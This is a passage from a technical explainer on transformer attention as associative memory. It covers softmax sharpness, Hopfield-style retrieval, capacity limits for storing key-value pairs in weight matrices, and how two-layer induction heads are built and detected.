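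Sharpness also depends on the length of the text. With 1,000 competitors at zero instead of two, a score of 6 wins only 29% of the weight. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that giving one of $N$ keys a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ requires a gap between the highest and lowest scores of at least

$$\log \frac{(N-1)(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

To receive 99.5% of the attention weight, a token must score 6.0 higher than its competitors when there are two of them, and 12.2 higher when there are 1,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that if the scores stay bounded, the weight on the relevant tokens falls in proportion to $1/n$ as the text length $n$ grows.

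Rux, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity*, define capacity as the largest number of positions that attention can tell apart almost perfectly, given the best possible keys and queries. Linear attention's capacity is at most its number of features, while softmax attention has infinite capacity even in two dimensions, provided its scores can be arbitrarily large. For example, if 1,000 keys are evenly spaced around a circle, the matching key needs a score of about 300,000 to exceed its neighbours' scores by 6.

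*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) analyses a task in which a single position holds the answer. The best softmax head makes no error at any length, but as length grows, the error of the best linear head approaches that of a model that ignores its input.

Heads in real language models are less sharp than the 99.5% example. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies "reader" heads, which look up earlier positions in the prompt that match the query. A simple softmax formula, fitted once per head, describes 124 of 125 such heads in Llama, with a median maximum error of 0.02. The fit holds for a fixed prompt length but not for longer prompts. Even the sharpest of these heads in Llama put 42–45% of their attention on the first position, known as the attention sink. In the example above, a sink with a score of 5.7 would take 42% of the weight and leave 57% for the right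 pair.

### One step of a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network is an older kind of associative memory. It starts from a damaged pattern and updates it repeatedly until it settles, ideally on the stored pattern closest to the start. The classic version can store about $0.14d$ random patterns of length $d$ if small errors are acceptable. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, give a modern version with the update rule

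$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\, \text{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$$

where the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns, $\xi$ is the current state and $\beta$ sets the sharpness. If the patterns are a head's keys, the state is its query and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, then the softmax gives exactly the head's attention weights. The Hopfield network uses these weights to average the keys, and the attention head uses them to average the values. An attention layer performs one such update, where a Hopfield network would usually repeat it.

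This equivalence holds for every softmax head, including an untrained one, so it is not evidence that a particular head retrieves anything. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update comes very close to a stored pattern if that pattern is well separated from the rest. They also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with $d$, although in one of their examples, with $d = 20$, the guaranteed number is only seven. In a transformer, the stored patterns are the keys of the current text, so these theorems apply to memory in the prompt and not to the number of facts the weights hold.

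Only measurement can show whether trained heads meet the separation condition. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens it took to make up 90% of a head's attention in BERT, an early language model. In the lower layers, many heads needed more than half of the tokens in the text. Heads that needed at most one token in 32 were common in the middle layers, but that is still up to 16 tokens in a 512-token text. Most heads averaged over groups of tokens.

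Averaging stored vectors can give a better answer than retrieving one of them exactly. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, trained a single attention layer to denoise one vector in a prompt that also contained many clean vectors. The clean vectors came from a shared structure, such as a sphere, that changed from prompt to prompt, and the correct answer was a new point on that structure. The trained layer came close to the best possible estimate with a single Hopfield-type update. Repeating the update could make the answer worse, because the state could drift to a distant point that no longer depended on the query.

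### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Researchers also describe the multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer, as a key-value memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write its output, leaving out constant terms, as

$$\sum_i f(k_i^\top x)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is a row of the layer's first matrix, $v_i$ is the matching row of its second, and $f$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the keys and values are trained weights, so this memory does not change with the text. As Ok and Lee (2026) point out in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, the same sum describes a linear layer if $f$ is the identity, and attention if the keys come from the text and $f$ is a softmax over them.

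| Store | Where the pairs come from | How it holds them | How it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK or OV matrix | Training | Summed in one matrix | By overlap alone |
| Linear attention | Current text | Summed in one matrix | By overlap alone |
| Softmax attention | Current text | One by one | Positions compete for a total weight of one |
| Feed-forward layer | Training | One by one | Each pair switches on independently |

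Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model with 4,096 pairs per layer. For each of 160 sampled keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as phrases ending in "substitutes" or text about television shows. The evidence for the values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top predicted token matched the token that followed its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, which is far above chance. In the lower layers, the rate was close to zero.

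These layers also rarely return a single stored value. A typical input activated 10–50% of a layer's pairs, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes that attention heads gather information about which text the model is reading and pass it to the feed-forward layers, which store sequences from training. The contrast between associations held in the prompt and those held in the weights disappears in the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, which, as Wang and Sato note, replaces the feed-forward layer with a single matrix.

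### How the weights address the prompt

A query finds a key in the prompt through the QK matrix. If that matrix is a weight memory, $W_{QK} = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, b_j a_i^\top$, then the score between positions $t$ and $s$ is

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\,(b_j^\top x_t)(a_i^\top x_s)$$

Each stored pair raises the score when the querying position contains $b_j$ and the attended position contains $a_i$. Bietti and colleagues describe trained key-query matrices as stores of such pairs, which focus attention on relevant tokens.

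Suppose the QK matrix links "who" to a direction shared by all personal names, with a strength of 6, and that all the vectors have length one and are otherwise orthogonal. After "Ana lost keys", a query from "who" gives the three words scores of 6, 0 and 0, so Ana gets 99.5% of the attention among them. With a strength of 2, Ana would get 79%. If the text says "Ben" instead, the same matrix retrieves Ben. Training therefore determines that "who" retrieves a name and how sharply it does so, but the name itself comes from the text. The OV matrix, a second memory stored in the weights, then determines what the head copies.

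The trained matrices also limit how precisely a head can select items from the prompt. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) distinguishes the number of items a memory can store from the key and query capacity needed to select the right one. In "Ana thanked Ben", each name scores 6 and receives 49.9% of the attention, although the cache holds separate keys and values for them. To tell the names apart, the head needs keys that contain something more specific than "name". An induction head gets such keys from an earlier head, which adds a label for the preceding token to each position.

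## How many pairs one matrix can hold

A head's QK and OV matrices have a fixed number of entries, so training can store only a limited number of pairs in them. Exact recall would limit a matrix of width $d$ to about $d$ pairs, but a language model only needs the right value to score highest. Under that weaker requirement, a matrix of width 128 can hold more than 1,000 pairs.

### How cross-talk adds up

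Suppose a weight memory stores $N$ pairs with strength one, $W = \sum_k v_k u_k^\top$, and all the vectors are random with length close to one. Looking up key $u_i$ and scoring the result against value $v_j$ gives

$$v_j^\top W u_i = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (v_j^\top v_k)(u_k^\top u_i)$$

For the correct value, the term $k = i$ contributes 1. Almost every other term is a product of two chance overlaps of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ each, so its size is about $1/d$. These terms have random signs and partly cancel, so $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$.

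With $d = 128$ and $N = 1{,}000$, that is 0.25. The recalled vector is mostly noise, which is about $\sqrt{N/d} = 2.8$ times as long as the correct value. But the noise is spread over 128 dimensions, so only a little of it points along any one value vector.

A correct score of 1 against a typical wrong score of 0.25 looks safe, but there are 999 wrong scores. The largest of $N$ Gaussian draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the mean (logarithms here are natural), so the strongest competitor reaches about

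$$\frac{\sqrt{2N \log N}}{d}$$

which is 0.92 in this example. Setting it equal to 1 gives $d^2 = 2N \log N$. This rough estimate turns out to be the exact limit for the best possible matrix, though the plain sum of outer products fails well before it.

### From a rough theorem to an exact threshold

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that capacity grows with $d^2$. They draw the embeddings at random from the unit sphere and give each key a different value. If $d^2$ exceeds $N$ by a factor of some power of $\log N$, then with high probability the plain sum gives the correct value the highest score for every key. One step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces this matrix. With orthogonal embeddings the limit would be $N = d$, so storing more pairs requires embeddings that overlap, which causes cross-talk.

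They also show that no other design could store many more pairs in the same number of bits. Naming one of $M$ values takes $\log_2 M$ bits, so a network needs at least $N \log_2 M$ bits to store $N$ independently chosen pairs. Their matrix works with a few bits per entry, so its total storage is within logarithmic factors of this bound.

Two groups found the exact limit in 2026. As $d$ and $N$ grow, the threshold is

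$$\frac{N \log N}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Below this threshold, some matrix almost certainly ranks all $N$ correct values first, and above it, almost certainly none does. Giorlandino and colleagues derived the threshold using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. Barnfield and colleagues, who had conjectured it independently, then proved it.

A counting argument explains the logarithm. A matrix chosen without regard to the pairs ranks the correct value first for a given key with probability $1/N$. If the outcomes for the $N$ keys were independent, it would succeed on all of them with probability $N^{-N} = e^{-N \log N}$. The matrix has $d^2$ adjustable numbers to compensate for this low probability, so $N \log N$ can grow only in proportion to $d^2$. The outcomes are not independent, because the keys share one set of competing values. Giorlandino and colleagues therefore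 analysed a variant in which each key has its own set of competing values, and in their simulations the two versions had indistinguishable capacity limits.

The proof that no matrix works above the threshold resembles the "not good" and "very bad" example. Each requirement is a linear inequality, $(v_i - v_j)^\top W u_i > 0$. If positive multiples of the left-hand sides add up to zero for every $W$, the inequalities cannot all hold. Barnfield and colleagues show that such multiples almost always exist when the number of pairs exceeds the threshold.

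For $d = 128$, the threshold is $N \log N = 8{,}192$, or about 1,160 pairs, nine per dimension. For $d = 768$, it is about 28,700 pairs. In general, each pair uses $2 \log N$ matrix entries, and the matrix stores about 0.72 bits per entry.

These figures are probably too low, because the threshold is a limit for very wide matrices and real ones approach it slowly. At the widths that Giorlandino and colleagues simulated, up to 512, trained matrices held more pairs than the limit predicts, though the measured thresholds extrapolate to $0.50 \pm 0.01$. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture the correction

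$$d^2 = N\,(2 \log N - 3 \log\log N)$$

which would raise the figure for $d = 128$ to about 1,830. The formula comes from a simplified model and omits smaller terms, so 1,830 is only an estimate. Their simulations support the coefficient of the correction: they measured $-2.97$ where the conjecture has $-3$.

### How the best matrix beats the plain sum

The plain sum works reliably only while $N \log N / d^2$ is below 1/8, a quarter of the best possible value. At $d = 128$ that is about 350 pairs.

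The cause is variation among the correct scores. Under the plain sum they average 1, but cross-talk makes them vary as much as the wrong scores, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The lowest of the $N$ correct scores is about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations below the average, and the highest wrong score for the same key is about as far above zero. The average correct score, measured in standard deviations, therefore has to be twice as high as a typical key would need. Cross-talk shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, so halving it takes twice the width and four times as many matrix entries.

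The best matrix removes most of that variation. In matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained with $d = 150$, the wrong scores still looked like Gaussian noise, but the correct scores varied much less and were just high enough to exceed the wrong ones.

Barnfield and colleagues get the same result with a matrix built in two steps. They reserve a small block of coordinates and store every pair in the rest as a plain sum. Then, for each pair whose correct score does not exceed the others by enough, they add an outer product in the reserved block, weighted by the shortfall. Even close to the threshold, these pairs are a vanishing share of the total, so a small block is enough.

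Ordinary training can find such a matrix. In the full-rank case, the usual prediction loss is convex. With a weak enough penalty on the size of the weights added, the matrix that minimizes the total ranks every correct value first whenever any matrix can.

An analyst who plotted only the singular values of a full-rank memory at capacity could mistake it for an untrained matrix. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along different directions. At capacity, their predicted distribution is the same as for a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, and the simulations match this prediction.

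Recall degrades gradually when a matrix holds too many pairs. Barnfield and colleagues also study a looser goal, in which the correct score only has to exceed the average of the top tenth of competing scores. This puts the correct value in roughly the top tenth, which may be enough if later layers can narrow down the candidates. The best matrix can meet this goal for nearly all keys up to about $N = 0.246\,d^2$, or 4,000 pairs at $d = 128$. With that many pairs, a plain sum would put the correct value in the top tenth for about 77% of keys.

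### What low rank costs a head

The rank of a head's QK or OV matrix is at most $d_{\text{head}}$, which is usually far below $d$. Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix of rank $m$ can store $N$ pairs if $md$ exceeds $N$ up to logarithmic factors. Capacity therefore scales with the number of trained parameters, which is $2md$ for a rank-$m$ matrix written as a product of two thin matrices.

Giorlandino and colleagues give the threshold for each rank. When a random Gaussian matrix is reduced to its largest singular values, up to the permitted rank, it retains a share of its total squared singular values. Half of that share replaces the 1/2 in the full-rank formula.

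| Rank as a fraction of d | Share of squared singular values | Threshold for N log N / d² |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 27% | 0.135 |
| 1/4 | 62% | 0.31 |
| 1/2 | 89% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |

(For half rank, a figure caption gives 0.46, but the paper's formula gives 0.447.) A matrix of the permitted rank can reach these values. The proof that no such matrix can exceed them covers only the variant in which every key has its own competitors, but simulations of the original problem show the same limits.

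Halving the rank lowers the threshold by only about a tenth, because the smaller singular values contribute little. The first row of the table corresponds to a head of width 64 in a model of width 768. Such a head could hold about 8,700 pairs, compared with 28,700 for a full-rank matrix. But it has only a sixth of the parameters, so it stores more pairs per parameter.

These numbers apply more directly to an OV matrix than to a QK matrix. The output of an OV matrix has to distinguish the right token from the rest of the vocabulary, whereas a QK matrix only has to separate the positions in the current text. But the gap between a QK matrix's scores has to be large, because otherwise the softmax spreads attention over several positions.

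### Facts in attention or in the feed-forward layer

In a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris", the answer depends on a subject (France) and a relation (capital). Nichani and colleagues designed a small task to see where a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer could store such facts. Each text contains one subject and one relation at random positions among noise tokens, followed by an end token, and the model must predict the answer. No two relations share an answer.

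They prove that either part of the network can hold all the facts:

- In the attention-only design, each head is responsible for some of the subjects and relations. Its QK matrix links the end token to those words, so the head ignores the noise. Its OV matrix maps a subject to the sum of all its answers, and a relation to the sum of all of its own. Only the right answer appears in both sums, as in the example where "France" and "capital" together favour Paris.
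- In the other design, the heads only find the subject and relation and pass on their vectors. The feed-forward layer maps the sum of the two to the answer. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, it needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to $SR$, the number of facts.

In both designs, the combined width of the heads must be at least about $S + R$, up to logarithmic factors, because the heads also need capacity to find the two relevant words.

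Experiments support this. For models of many shapes, the researchers searched for the largest set of facts each model could learn with at least 99% accuracy, and the size of that set grew in proportion to the total number of parameters. On a fixed set of 1,024 facts, more attention parameters could make up for a smaller feed-forward layer, or the reverse, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the subject and relation. Capacity alone therefore does not predict where a trained model stores a fact.

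In a simplified version with linear attention and many more subjects than relations, Nichani and colleagues prove that the model first learns the relations and ignores the subjects. If asked for the capital of France at this stage, it would name a random capital. They call this a hallucination stage, and they saw a similar plateau in the loss of a softmax head with random embeddings.

### Capacity as a reason for many heads

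The usual explanation for having many heads is that a token may need information from several places at once. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that many heads would help even if each token needed to attend to only one other token.

In the paper's setup, each of $n$ items must attend to one fixed partner whenever that partner is in the text. The question is how much total key width this requires, where total key width is the number of heads times the key width of each. Specifying $n$ partners takes about $n \log n$ bits, and the query and key matrices have $2d$ entries per unit of key width, so the total key width must grow at least as fast as $n \log n / d$.

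The paper's construction achieves this rate with many small heads but not with a single large one. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, each item's embedding overlaps with those of many other items, so a query meant for one partner also partly matches others. This interference grows with the number of items a head handles. Dividing the items into groups of $d$, with one head per group, keeps it manageable. A single head handling all the items would need a key width of about $(n/d)^2 \log n$.

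Trained models followed the predicted rate. For $n$ from 64 to 512 items and embedding width $d$ from 16 to 64, the smallest budget that worked was close to $1.19\, n \log n / d$, and the best number of heads grew roughly in proportion to $n/d$. These models took the maximum score over heads instead of applying a softmax, but using many heads also worked best in versions with a softmax.

The most realistic test used a complete transformer block with frozen token embeddings from GPT-2. The model had to recall a query token's partner from among 6,144 tokens, find the one slot in the prompt that contained the partner, and output the other token in that slot. With several heads and a total key width of 512, accuracy came close to 100%. A single head of the same width never got much above 81%, and in some runs it failed completely.

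It is less clear that the single head failed for lack of capacity. According to the paper, the penalty for using one head applies to its own construction and is not a lower bound for every design. The low-rank theorem of Nichani and colleagues suggests that a better design exists, since one matrix of rank $m$ can hold about $md$ pairs, which matches the rate for many heads up to logarithmic factors. By the threshold for a matrix with 1/12 of full rank, even a head of width 64 could link about 8,700 pairs of independent random embeddings, more than the 6,144 in the test. GPT-2's embeddings are not random, and each slot in the test mixed two tokens, so some loss is expected. Some runs failed completely while others did not, which suggests that training was also a cause. The experiment is good evidence that splitting a head helps in practice, but weaker evidence that capacity is the reason.

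### Assumptions that real models break

The theorems assume one-to-one pairs. If many keys share a value, capacity can fall to about $d$. For example, if every key has the value "yes" or "no", only the difference between the two scores matters, and that difference depends on $d$ numbers, $W^\top(v_{\text{yes}} - v_{\text{no}})$, however many entries the matrix has. Many facts are partly like this, as when hundreds of cities belong to the same country. Words also tend to have several plausible continuations, and a model has to give each a suitable probability instead of ranking one first.

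The thresholds also give every pair equal weight, but some facts appear in text far more often than others. A model that cannot store every fact does best to store the most common ones. Nichani and colleagues show that if the frequency of the $x$-th most common fact is proportional to $x^{-a}$, with $a > 1$, the expected loss of a memory of $B$ bits cannot fall faster than $B^{1-a}$. With $a = 1.5$, halving the loss would take about four times as much memory.

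The assumption of random embeddings also fails in real models, because related words tend to get similar vectors. The other vectors in the residual stream add more cross-talk.

Other departures from the theory make storage easier. The limits apply to arbitrary pairings, where a key gives no clue to its value, and a regular pattern can take much less capacity. Suppose a head has to copy every token, in a model that uses the same vectors as embeddings and unembeddings. An OV matrix that projects onto 64 of 768 dimensions gives the right token a typical score of $64/768$, while the scores of wrong tokens are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{64}/768$. The right token is then 8 standard deviations above zero, and the highest-scoring of 50,000 wrong tokens reaches only about 4.7. The head can copy far more than 8,700 different tokens because it applies one rule to all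 of them.

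## The induction head, matrix by matrix

An induction head relies on a label that an earlier head writes at each position. A model with one attention layer has no earlier head, so it shows what attention can do without the label.

### What a single layer can store

In a one-layer model without multilayer perceptrons, each head's effect on the prediction involves three tokens: the token A that it attends to, the token B where it writes, and the token C whose logit it changes. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram and write it "A … B C". Two tables contain all of a head's skip-trigrams:

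$$W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

The left table gives B's attention score for A, and the right table gives how much attending to A raises the logit of C. Each has one row and one column per vocabulary token.

Many of the largest entries Elhage and colleagues found describe copying. The attended token raises its own probability, but only at places where it would be a plausible next word. Other entries encode bits of factual knowledge. For example, attending from "K" back to "Israel" raises the probability of "nes", as in "Knesset". A few entries resemble induction. Tokenizers often have a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space, but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph".

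The "keep … in bay" error from the first section follows from this format. A head's effect is roughly a product $f_1(A,B)\,f_2(A,C)$, so no factor depends on both B and C. Several heads give a sum of such products. Two heads are enough to separate "in mind" from "at bay", but a relation with thousands of independent combinations would need far more heads than a layer has.

Induction is harder still, because it depends on the token before A, which appears in neither table. For example, the next token should be b after "a b c d a" and d after "a d c b a". Both texts contain the same tokens, so a one-layer head that ignores position computes the same scores and the same output at the final a, and it must be wrong in at least one case. Position vectors distinguish these two texts, but in general the earlier a can be at any position.

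Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. Suppose a single layer with $h$ heads of width $m$ and $p$ bits per number does this correctly for every text of length $n$. Then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$, even with an alphabet of three symbols. The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages:

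1. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^*$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice does not know which bit Bob needs, so the message must be at least $k$ bits long.
2. Together they define the text $e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 \dots e_k f_k\,?$, where $e_i$ is "?" if $i = i^*$ and 0 otherwise. The bit after the earlier "?" is $f_{i^*}$, so a model that solves the induction task outputs Bob's answer at the end.
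3. At the last position, each head outputs a weighted average over all positions. In one layer, what a position contributes depends only on its own token and place, so Alice can add up the contributions of the $f_i$ without knowing $i^*$. She sends Bob the average value vector of her positions and the logarithm of their total weight, which takes about $mp$ bits per head, up to a constant factor.
4. Bob adds the contributions of the $e_i$ and finishes the computation. A message of about $hmp$ bits has therefore done the work of $k = (n-1)/2$ bits.

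The proof allows any function to process the head outputs at each position, so adding a multilayer perceptron after the attention layer would not let a one-layer model avoid the bound. With two layers, step 3 fails because the vector at $f_i$ can contain information about $e_i$ by the second layer, and Alice does not have that information. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, a constant width and about $\log n$ bits per number. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of explicit constructions, cites the one-layer bound as the reason its induction head uses more than one layer.

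The theorem describes how size must grow with length. A layer with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16 bits per number has $hmp \approx 147{,}000$, while the models that Elhage and colleagues studied read at most 2,048 tokens, so the bound does not rule out induction in a layer of that size at that length. The evidence that one-layer models of this kind do not learn induction comes from experiments.

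### Three memories in two layers

Bietti and colleagues build the two-layer circuit from three weight memories. Write $e_a$ for the embedding of token $a$ and $p_t$ for the vector of position $t$. A prime marks a vector that has passed through the first layer's OV matrix, so $e'_a = W^1_{OV}\, e_a$. That matrix is random, so $e'_a$ is a remapped embedding that serves as a new label for $a$. The memories are

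$$W^1_{QK} = \sum_{t \ge 2} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W^2_{QK} = \sum_a e_a\, e_a'^{\,\top}, \qquad W^2_O = \sum_b w_U(b)\, \big(W^2_V e_b\big)^\top$$

- $W^1_{QK}$ links each position to the one before it, which makes the first layer's head a previous-token head.
- $W^2_{QK}$ links a token to the relabelled copy of itself that the previous-token head leaves one position later.
- $W^2_O$ links each token, relabelled by the random value matrix $W^2_V$, to its own unembedding vector, and so to its own logit.

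Take the text "s a b c a", where s is a start token that never recurs. The model should predict b.

| Position | Token | Residual stream at the start | Added by the previous-token head | Induction head's score from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | $e_s + p_1$ | $e'_s + p'_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | a | $e_a + p_2$ | $e'_s + p'_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | b | $e_b + p_3$ | $e'_a + p'_2$ | 1 |
| 4 | c | $e_c + p_4$ | $e'_b + p'_3$ | 0 |
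| 5 | a | $e_a + p_5$ | $e'_c + p'_4$ | 0 |

1. In the first layer, the stream at position 3 contains $p_3$, which $W^1_{QK}$ links to $p_2$. The head therefore attends from position 3 to position 2. The token embeddings do not affect the score, because this matrix has no entries for them. The same happens at every other position except the first, which can only attend to itself.
2. The head passes everything it finds at position 2 through $W^1_{OV}$ and adds the result, $e'_a + p'_2$, at position 3. The stream there now holds both the token b and a label meaning "the token before this was a".
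3. In the second layer, the query at position 5 contains $e_a$, which $W^2_{QK}$ links to $e'_a$. Only position 3 contains $e'_a$, so only position 3 gets a score of 1.
4. The induction head reads the whole stream at position 3, $e_b + p_3 + e'_a + p'_2$. Of these four vectors, only $e_b$ has an entry in the output memory once $W^2_V$ has relabelled it. The other three return almost nothing.
5. The head adds $w_U(b)$ at position 5, which raises the logit of b.

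The label $e'_a$ serves as an address, the $e_a$ at position 5 is the pointer that finds it, and $e_b$ is the payload.

Scores of 1 and 0 are too close together for a softmax to concentrate attention on one position. Even with perfect labels, position 3 would get only 40% of the attention. If both QK memories have a strength of 6, it gets about 99%. A text of 256 tokens would need a strength of about 10 to reach the same share. Training can increase the strength by scaling up the two matrices. The construction also has no rule for a token without an earlier match, so all scores are near zero and the head returns a blend of everything in the text. In this case, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to the start token. Its value vector is small, so the head adds very little.

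### Why the copy needs a new label

Suppose the previous-token head copied $e_a$ unchanged, and the induction head matched $e_a$ instead of $e'_a$. Positions 2 and 5 hold the token a, and position 3 holds the copy of $e_a$, so all three would match and each would get a third of the attention. The output memory would return every embedding at those positions, including the copy. The logit of a would rise by 1 and that of b by only 1/3, so the model would predict a after a.

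Relabelling prevents both mistakes. The head can match "the token before this was a" without matching "the token here is a". The label adds nothing to the output, because the output memory has no entry for it.

The two heads are linked by K-composition, through the product $W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}$. For two tokens $a$ and $c$, this product gives

$$e_a^\top\, W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}\, e_c = \sum_k (e_a^\top e_k)(e_k'^{\,\top} e'_c) \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

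Together, the two matrices test whether the current token equals the token before the attended position.

Capacity is no obstacle at the scale of these experiments. With 65 tokens, 256 positions and a width of 128, the memories hold 255, 65 and 65 pairs, and a plain sum of that width can hold about 350. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at width 768 would exceed the limit for arbitrary pairs, but these pairs follow a rule. For $N$ random embeddings with $N$ much larger than $d$, the sum $\sum_a e_a e_a^\top$ is close to $N/d$ times the identity matrix, so

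$$W^2_{QK} = \Big(\sum_a e_a e_a^\top\Big)\big(W^1_{OV}\big)^\top \approx \frac{N}{d}\,\big(W^1_{OV}\big)^\top$$

The 50,000 outer products add up to a single operation that turns any label back into the token's ordinary embedding. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported the same arrangement in trained two-layer models, where the previous-token head's OV matrix copies the token into a new subspace and the induction head's QK matrix copies it back.

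### A test with planted pairs

To see whether training produces this circuit, Bietti and colleagues generated sequences of characters that mix general statistics with facts true only of one sequence. Most characters follow each other with the frequencies found in a small collection of Shakespeare, but a few trigger characters are exceptions. Each sequence pairs every trigger with a partner, drawn at random in most experiments, which follows every occurrence of the trigger in that sequence. If q is a trigger with the partner x, then x follows every q in the sequence, but in the next sequence q's partner may be m.

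The model cannot know a trigger's partner the first time the trigger appears, so the researchers measured accuracy from the second occurrence on. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted over 99% of these partners correctly when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when each sequence had new triggers. A one-layer model reached about 55%. That is far better than guessing among 65 characters, probably because partners appear unusually often in their own sequence, so raising the probability of every frequent character helps.

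In the two-layer models, the first layer's head always attended to the previous character. The second layer's head behaved differently depending on the training data. With fixed triggers, it searched for earlier matches only when the current character was one of those triggers, as if $W^2_{QK}$ contained only the triggers' outer products. With random triggers, it responded to every repeated character, including ordinary ones whose next character varies. The model then has to weigh the copied character against the usual letter-pair frequencies, which the construction stores as log frequencies in a fourth memory, the feed-forward layer. Fixed triggers avoid this conflict because the model can leave them out of that memory.

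These accuracies come from ordinary transformers, in which every matrix is trained. The three memories describe a simplified version in which the embeddings and several other matrices keep their random starting values. Bietti and colleagues call the construction surprisingly faithful to what the simplified model learns, and they get similar results with more complex architectures. But each matrix has an identifiable function only in the simplified model, and those functions stop being identifiable as heads and layers are added.

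### Defining an induction head by what it does

In a large model, reading the circuit off the weights is hard. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must have two properties:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token.
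- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The tokens are random so that ordinary language statistics cannot help. On natural text, a simple copying head might attend to the right word only because that word is a plausible continuation.

To measure prefix matching, the researchers generate 25 random tokens, repeat them until there are four copies in a row, and put a start token in front. They then record how much attention each token gives to the positions that an induction head should choose. With the start token at position 0 and a block of $\ell$ tokens, the score is

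$$\frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I}\; \sum_{m} A_{i,\; i - \ell m + 1}$$

Here $I$ is the set of positions in the second and later copies, $m$ counts back through the earlier copies, and $A$ is the attention weight. In "a b c a b c", for instance, $\ell = 3$, and the "a" at position 4 should attend to the "b" at position 2. A perfect head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.03.

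The copying score uses a separate sequence of 25 random tokens. It multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix, subtracts the average logit and sets negative values to zero. It then takes the attended token's share of the remaining increase and rescales it to run from −1 to 1.

The prefix-matching and copying scores are both continuous, so researchers must choose where to draw the line between induction heads and other heads, although Olsson and colleagues find a clear group of heads that score far above chance. Some of these heads copy weakly. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. On ordinary text, this head helps translate between English, French and German, and later layers probably need to process its output further.

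The prefix-matching score can be computed from only a few runs of the model, without analyzing its weights, and researchers still use it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses it to track the growth of induction heads in four models with 14 to 160 million parameters.

### Testing the weights for copying

The definition by mechanism asks for the circuit itself: an earlier head that shifts token information forward by one place, a QK matrix that matches the shifted token against the current one, and an OV matrix that copies. Two products of weight matrices should then map each token to itself:

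$$M_{OV} = W_U W^2_{OV} W_E, \qquad M_{QK} = W_E^\top W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV} W_E$$

Elhage and colleagues summarise each of these huge matrices by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M_{OV}$ is a weighted combination of tokens that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, $Mv = \lambda v$. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. The tokens involved might be all plural words, or a single word in its different capitalisations. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. A copying matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, so the ratio

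$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

should be close to 1. The calculation is cheap, because two products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. A matrix with 50,000 rows and columns reduces to one with 64, the width of the head.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads have strongly positive eigenvalues for both copying and matching. This result isn't circular, even though the researchers originally picked out these heads because they composed strongly with the previous-token head. Strong composition only means that $M_{QK}$ is large. It does not make the eigenvalues positive, and it does not constrain $M_{OV}$.

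Positive eigenvalues do not prove that a matrix copies every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

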